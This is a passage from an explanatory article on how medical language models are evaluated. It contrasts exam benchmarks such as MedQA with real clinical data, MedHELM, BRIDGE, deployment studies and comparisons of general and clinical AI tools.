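A correct exam answer makes almost no difference for GPT-4 (29% against 26%) but a large one for Biomerge (49% against 19%). The gap is at least 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The calculation assumes that every question carries equal weight and that the MedQA scores come from the same questions as the matched cases. Rounding in the published figures could also change β by up to about four points.

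GPT-4's small gap may be partly an artefact. Alaa and colleagues report that GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, but they don't say how often. If they counted each non-response as an error, that would lower both α and β and narrow the gap between them. In the other models, some of the gap may come from common diseases. A model that tends to guess pneumonia will do well on exam questions about pneumonia and on real patients with pneumonia, even if it reasons badly about both.

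The exam is much less use for choosing between these models. Llama 3 came sixth out of seven on MedQA and first on the real cases. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the two scores is about zero, and leaving out GPT-4 raises it only to about 0.1. Seven models are too few to overturn Kim and Yoon's result, but people mostly use benchmark scores to choose between models. Also, the paper's text lists GPT-4 first on MedQA, while its table has PMY MedLlama ahead, at 75% to 71%.

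It's hard to tell why accuracy fell so far on the real cases. The models no longer had answer options to choose from, though Alaa and colleagues found that adding more options to MedQA questions also lowers scores. The notes contained far more medical concepts than the vignettes, and many were irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also has more questions about diagnosis, and fewer about treatment, as a share of the total than real practice does. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable, since two doctors can choose different drugs for the same patient. Alaa and colleagues accept that matching cases by the correct answer may not be the best way to find similar ones.

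In their abstract for the ICML machine learning conference, Alaa and colleagues fairly describe these as "proof-of-concept experiments". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models can do with a patient's notes, though the method would work just as well on newer models.

### Questions that people and models find hard

Newer models have been tested on exams taken by thousands of people, so models and people can be compared question by question. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) used the January 2026 sittings of Spain's four specialty-entry exams for health professions. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with two prompts, for 12 set-ups in total. These models date from late 2025, so they are about a year old but much newer than those in the other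 two studies.

The best set-up answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. All 12 set-ups were right on 80.7% of the questions that the researchers could compare with human results. The strongest set-ups had very similar scores, as on MedQA.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón then compared the share of people who got each question right with the share of model set-ups that did. The rank correlation was 0.40 (95% CI 0.34 to 0.45), so the questions that were hard for people were only moderately likely to be hard for models.

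Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. When every set-up gets the same four fifths of the questions right, those questions all tie as easiest for the models, however much they differ in difficulty for people. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models with the same kind of ability as people but more of it. The simulation gave a correlation of 0.63, well above that for the real models. Questions with images may explain part of the gap, because the real models did worse on them even when they received the image.

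When a model chose a wrong option, it picked the wrong answer most popular among people about as often as the researchers' baseline predicted. The models differed from people more in which questions they got wrong than in which wrong answers they chose.

A hospital has reason to read the same high score differently for a doctor and a model. A doctor who gets 95% on an exam probably missed mostly questions that other doctors also find hard. A model with the same score may have missed some that most doctors would get right.

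## What should replace exam questions

Most of Raji's suggestions in the Science News interview are about finding out how people use these systems before anyone writes a test. Researchers could interview clinicians about their workflow and, during a pilot, collect what staff type into a model and the answers they get. They could also "red team" a model by gathering people to try to make it fail, as Daneshjou has done. Raji and colleagues are also trying to get usage data from hospitals, with patient details anonymised.

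Records like these would probably change the questions. Exam writers ask for a diagnosis, such as gout, but a pilot log might show doctors asking whether a drug is safe for a patient whose last kidney test was two years ago, or pasting in twelve pages of notes without a question.

Raji also wants hospitals to publish inventories of the AI products they use, ideally with the workflows around them, and vendors to disclose how they currently test their products. An inventory would be fairly cheap to produce and would add to the scarce evidence on how hospitals use these tools, though it wouldn't show whether they work. Raji talks of asking for this transparency rather than requiring it, and a vendor with poor tests has little reason to agree.

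Raji wants shared tests, rather than a personal benchmark for every user, that are "way more grounded than multiple-choice tests". This leaves open what those tests should be. Since the editorial, Daneshjou and Alsentzer have helped to build a new benchmark suite, MedHELM, while Raji has joined Alaa and colleagues in arguing that the field should check its benchmarks first.

### Building better benchmarks

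MedHELM starts from a list of medical tasks. Suhana Bedi, who led the JAMA review that found only 5% of studies used patient data, and her colleagues turned the tasks in that review into a draft list of 98. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties checked the list, rated its coverage at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The final version has 121 tasks in five categories: decision support, clinical notes, communication with patients, research and administration. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, the suite's 37 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories, but 15 subcategories have only one benchmark each.

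In a preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain how a dataset becomes a test. Each item has a context (the raw material, such as a patient's notes) and a prompt (a fixed instruction). Most items have a reference answer, and all have a metric, the rule for scoring. For example, the context might be the record of a patient on blood thinners, and the prompt might be an instruction to calculate the patient's HAS-BLED score, an estimate of bleeding risk. If the reference answer is 4 and the metric is exact match, a model that answers 3 scores zero.

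Exact-match scoring doesn't work for free text such as a discharge letter, so a jury of three models marks it instead. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each rate accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. All three jurors were also among the nine models under test. This overlap seems to be a limited problem, because when the researchers tried other juries, the same models came top and bottom on 12 of the 13 free-text benchmarks. But the jurors' average ratings for clarity were between 4.74 and 4.97, so a third of each score is close to the maximum for every model.

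There is limited evidence that the jury marks like a doctor. Its agreement of 0.47 with clinicians is based on 56 answers from two benchmarks, and the preprint reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. Agreement was 0.63 on answers to patients' questions but only 0.31 on clinical notes. On those notes, clinicians agreed with one another at 0.46, and a simple measure of text overlap did better than the jury. The models' high scores for clinical notes depend on this jury.

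DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did best overall, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models. The models consistently struggled to calculate medical values from notes, write database queries and assign billing codes. Those results don't depend on the jury, and such weaknesses wouldn't show up in an exam score.

### The gap between 92 and 44.8

MedHELM still includes MedQA and other exam questions, but *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Alsentzer also worked on, leaves them out. It has 87 tasks from 59 datasets in nine languages. Of these tasks, 68 come from patient records or case reports and 19 from online consultations between patients and doctors.

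Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reports that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE. Those scores come from two different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exams and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. Medical Economics went further and took 44.8% to mean that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

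The score of 44.8 is an average over tasks with different scoring rules. On the public leaderboard kept by a team at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 96.3 on a task on brain MRI reports and 1.4 on one on cancer coding. There is no human baseline, so we don't know what a good doctor would score.

The format of the answers also seems to matter a lot. When Wu and colleagues gave the models five worked examples of each task, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the best score in the study. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so the models probably lost some of their original points by giving the wrong kind of answer for the task.

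The two scales therefore can't be compared point for point, so the drop from 92 to 44 doesn't measure how much ability a model loses on real text. The results for single tasks are more useful. Even with examples, accuracy on medical coding stayed at around 15%, and a hospital considering one of these models for billing should take that seriously whatever the model's exam score.

### Testing the benchmarks first

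Alaa and colleagues don't think using real data is enough to make a benchmark valid. They say MedHELM's design choices still need checking, and the jury's poor agreement on clinical notes suggests they have a point. They want hospitals to test public benchmarks against their own records, much as the researchers did when they matched MedQA questions to real cases. Hospitals would report only the results, so no patient data would leave the hospital. For instance, a hospital might test ten models on MedQA and on its own discharge letters, and report that the two rankings correlate at 0.3. Leaderboards would then rank the benchmarks themselves, and developers could choose ones validated by hospitals like those they hope to sell to.

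*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) audits 56 medical benchmarks and finds a "profound disconnect from clinical practice", contamination risks and little attention to safety.

The proposal gives hospitals little incentive to validate a benchmark, though. To do so, a hospital has to run the models on a set of its own cases with agreed answers. It then knows which model does best on its own patients and hardly needs the public benchmark. The benefit goes to researchers and smaller hospitals without such data, so somebody would probably have to pay the large hospitals to do the work. They would also have to repeat it as models improve, because a benchmark that separates weak models well may be useless for strong ones, as has happened with MedQA.

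### Studying models in use

In *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that no benchmark can justify deployment and that benchmarks should only pick out promising candidates. They cite models that topped benchmarks but then failed at related clinical tasks, and others with modest scores that brought clinical benefits. They want deployment justified by other evidence, such as prospective studies, which set out in advance what to measure and then follow a system in use. An earlier version of their abstract made the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness.

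The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Nigam Shah, one of the paper's authors, is also the last author of the MedHELM preprint. Wu and colleagues describe BRIDGE as a starting point for choosing models, and *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real cardiology data, states that its results don't support autonomous use of any model it covers. Nearly everyone accepts benchmarks as a way to screen models, but they disagree about how much a hospital still has to find out afterwards.

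Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, roughly quantify this by reanalysing a randomised study by Bean and colleagues. Participants tried to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it, with or without a language model's help. They worked from written scenarios, not their own symptoms, so the study wasn't a trial in actual care.

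| Test | Correct condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, complete case written by doctors | 95% |
| Model alone, one message in a participant's words | 83% |
| Model in a back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| Participant's own answer after using the model | 34% |

The 34% was no better than the result for people without a model. A benchmark built from real users' messages and conversations could have revealed the first 31 points of the drop. The other 30 appeared only when people had to make the decision themselves. Raman and colleagues warn that the split may not hold elsewhere, and the 30 points are a remainder, so they may include other differences between the tests. Still, the split suggests that Raji's pilot logs would help a good deal but wouldn't be enough.

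Raman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of health workers who used a language model while testing patients for conditions such as malaria. The model led the workers to rethink tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes it helped to write. But they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them, a failure the study would have missed if it had measured only the workers' opinions.

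The Epic Sepsis Model provides a useful example of figures from actual care. It warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, though it isn't a language model. Researchers tested its second version prospectively at several centres. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* gives the 2026 results, an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 but a positive predictive value of only 0.13 to 0.26. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, so these are good scores. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, so there were about three to seven false alarms for every true one.

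Both results can be true because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model flags 40 of them plus 15% of the other 950. It raises 40 true alerts and about 143 false ones, so only 22% of its alerts are correct. A benchmark with a realistic share of sepsis patients could have predicted the false alarms, but not whether busy nurses would keep responding to the alerts.

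### Cost, privacy and speed

Cost is the strongest argument for benchmarks. Running MedHELM costs between US$805 and US$1,850 per model, and for a cheap model nearly all of that goes on the jury. Its developers admit that even this could be too expensive for poorer institutions. Wu and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses need clinical trials, but say that trials are slow and expensive and can't cover every use. Alaa and colleagues add that most researchers can't build a model into a health system to study it. Zhang and colleagues propose changing policy to give sellers and buyers of these systems a reason to run such studies.

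Protecting patients' privacy makes results harder to reproduce. MedHELM keeps 14 of its datasets private, which also keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders must submit their models to the MedHELM team and trust the scores. Alaa and colleagues' plan would protect records better, but each hospital would report a figure that nobody else could check. A study of a model in use is even harder to repeat, because the staff, patients and software will all be different the next time.

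DiMe (the Digital Medicine Society) warns in a landscape report that many systems in the published literature no longer resemble those in use. This delay is a real problem for trials, but it also affects benchmark papers. When MedHELM appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, its newest model dated from February 2025, though its public leaderboard can be updated faster. Alaa and colleagues consider the objection that any fixed benchmark will lose relevance as drugs and patient populations change, but reply that benchmarks will probably remain the easiest way to reproduce and evaluate new models.

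Raman and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark, then checking its assumptions against real conversations, and only then studying what people do with the model's advice. This seems sensible, since a hospital can reject bad models early and pay for the expensive study only when a model might work.

### Whether a different test picks a different model

A hospital that only wants to choose between models may not need the better tests if exam scores would lead it to the same choice. MedHELM's published scores allow a rough check. Across its nine models, the rank correlation between MedQA score and overall win rate is about 0.81. The same calculation gives about 0.76 for clinical notes and 0.52 for administration. For these models, then, exam scores predicted note-writing fairly well, at least as the jury marked it, and administrative work less well. However, nine models is a small sample,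 and it includes some small, cheap ones that almost any test would put near the bottom.

Vishwanath and colleagues' final study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, compares general-purpose models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Besides the 500 MedQA questions, it uses 500 prompts from HealthBench and 100 queries that physicians had typed into an internal chatbot at the hospital system NYU Langone. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the physicians' queries. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. For example, an answer might earn points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

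The preprint gives these scores for the first two tests:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The order is the same on both tests except for the bottom two, which were too close to separate on either. But the general models led the clinical tools by an average of 5 points on MedQA and 17 on HealthBench. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the HealthBench answers, which may have helped GPT-5. It's harder to see why it would have helped Gemini and Claude.

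The general models also did better than the clinical tools on the physicians' queries, where the clinical tools roughly matched Google's AI Overview, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. OpenEvidence complained that models had already seen the questions, but that can't easily explain this result, because the queries came from a hospital's internal system.

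The main criticism comes from a blogger, galsapir (2026), in *what did they actually measure?*. The key comparisons use only the 74 of 100 queries that all six systems in this part of the study answered. Readers can't see the answers that clinicians marked as wrong, or any of the queries except one, which asks for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. Doctors usually want a reference tool to give them the relevant guideline and a source for it, but the study didn't score citations. The systems also differed more in clarity than in correctness. On Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no consistent ranking from one query to the next) to 1 (the same ranking every time), clarity scored about 0.29 and correctness about 0.14.

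These are good reasons not to conclude that doctors should replace OpenEvidence with a general chatbot, but weaker reasons to doubt the broad ranking, since three quite different tests put the general models ahead. A hospital choosing between these systems for everyday questions would have seen much the same ranking from MedQA alone, though with little idea of how large the differences were. None of the three tests measured whether patients did better, and Vishwanath and colleagues call for clinical trials that would measure this.
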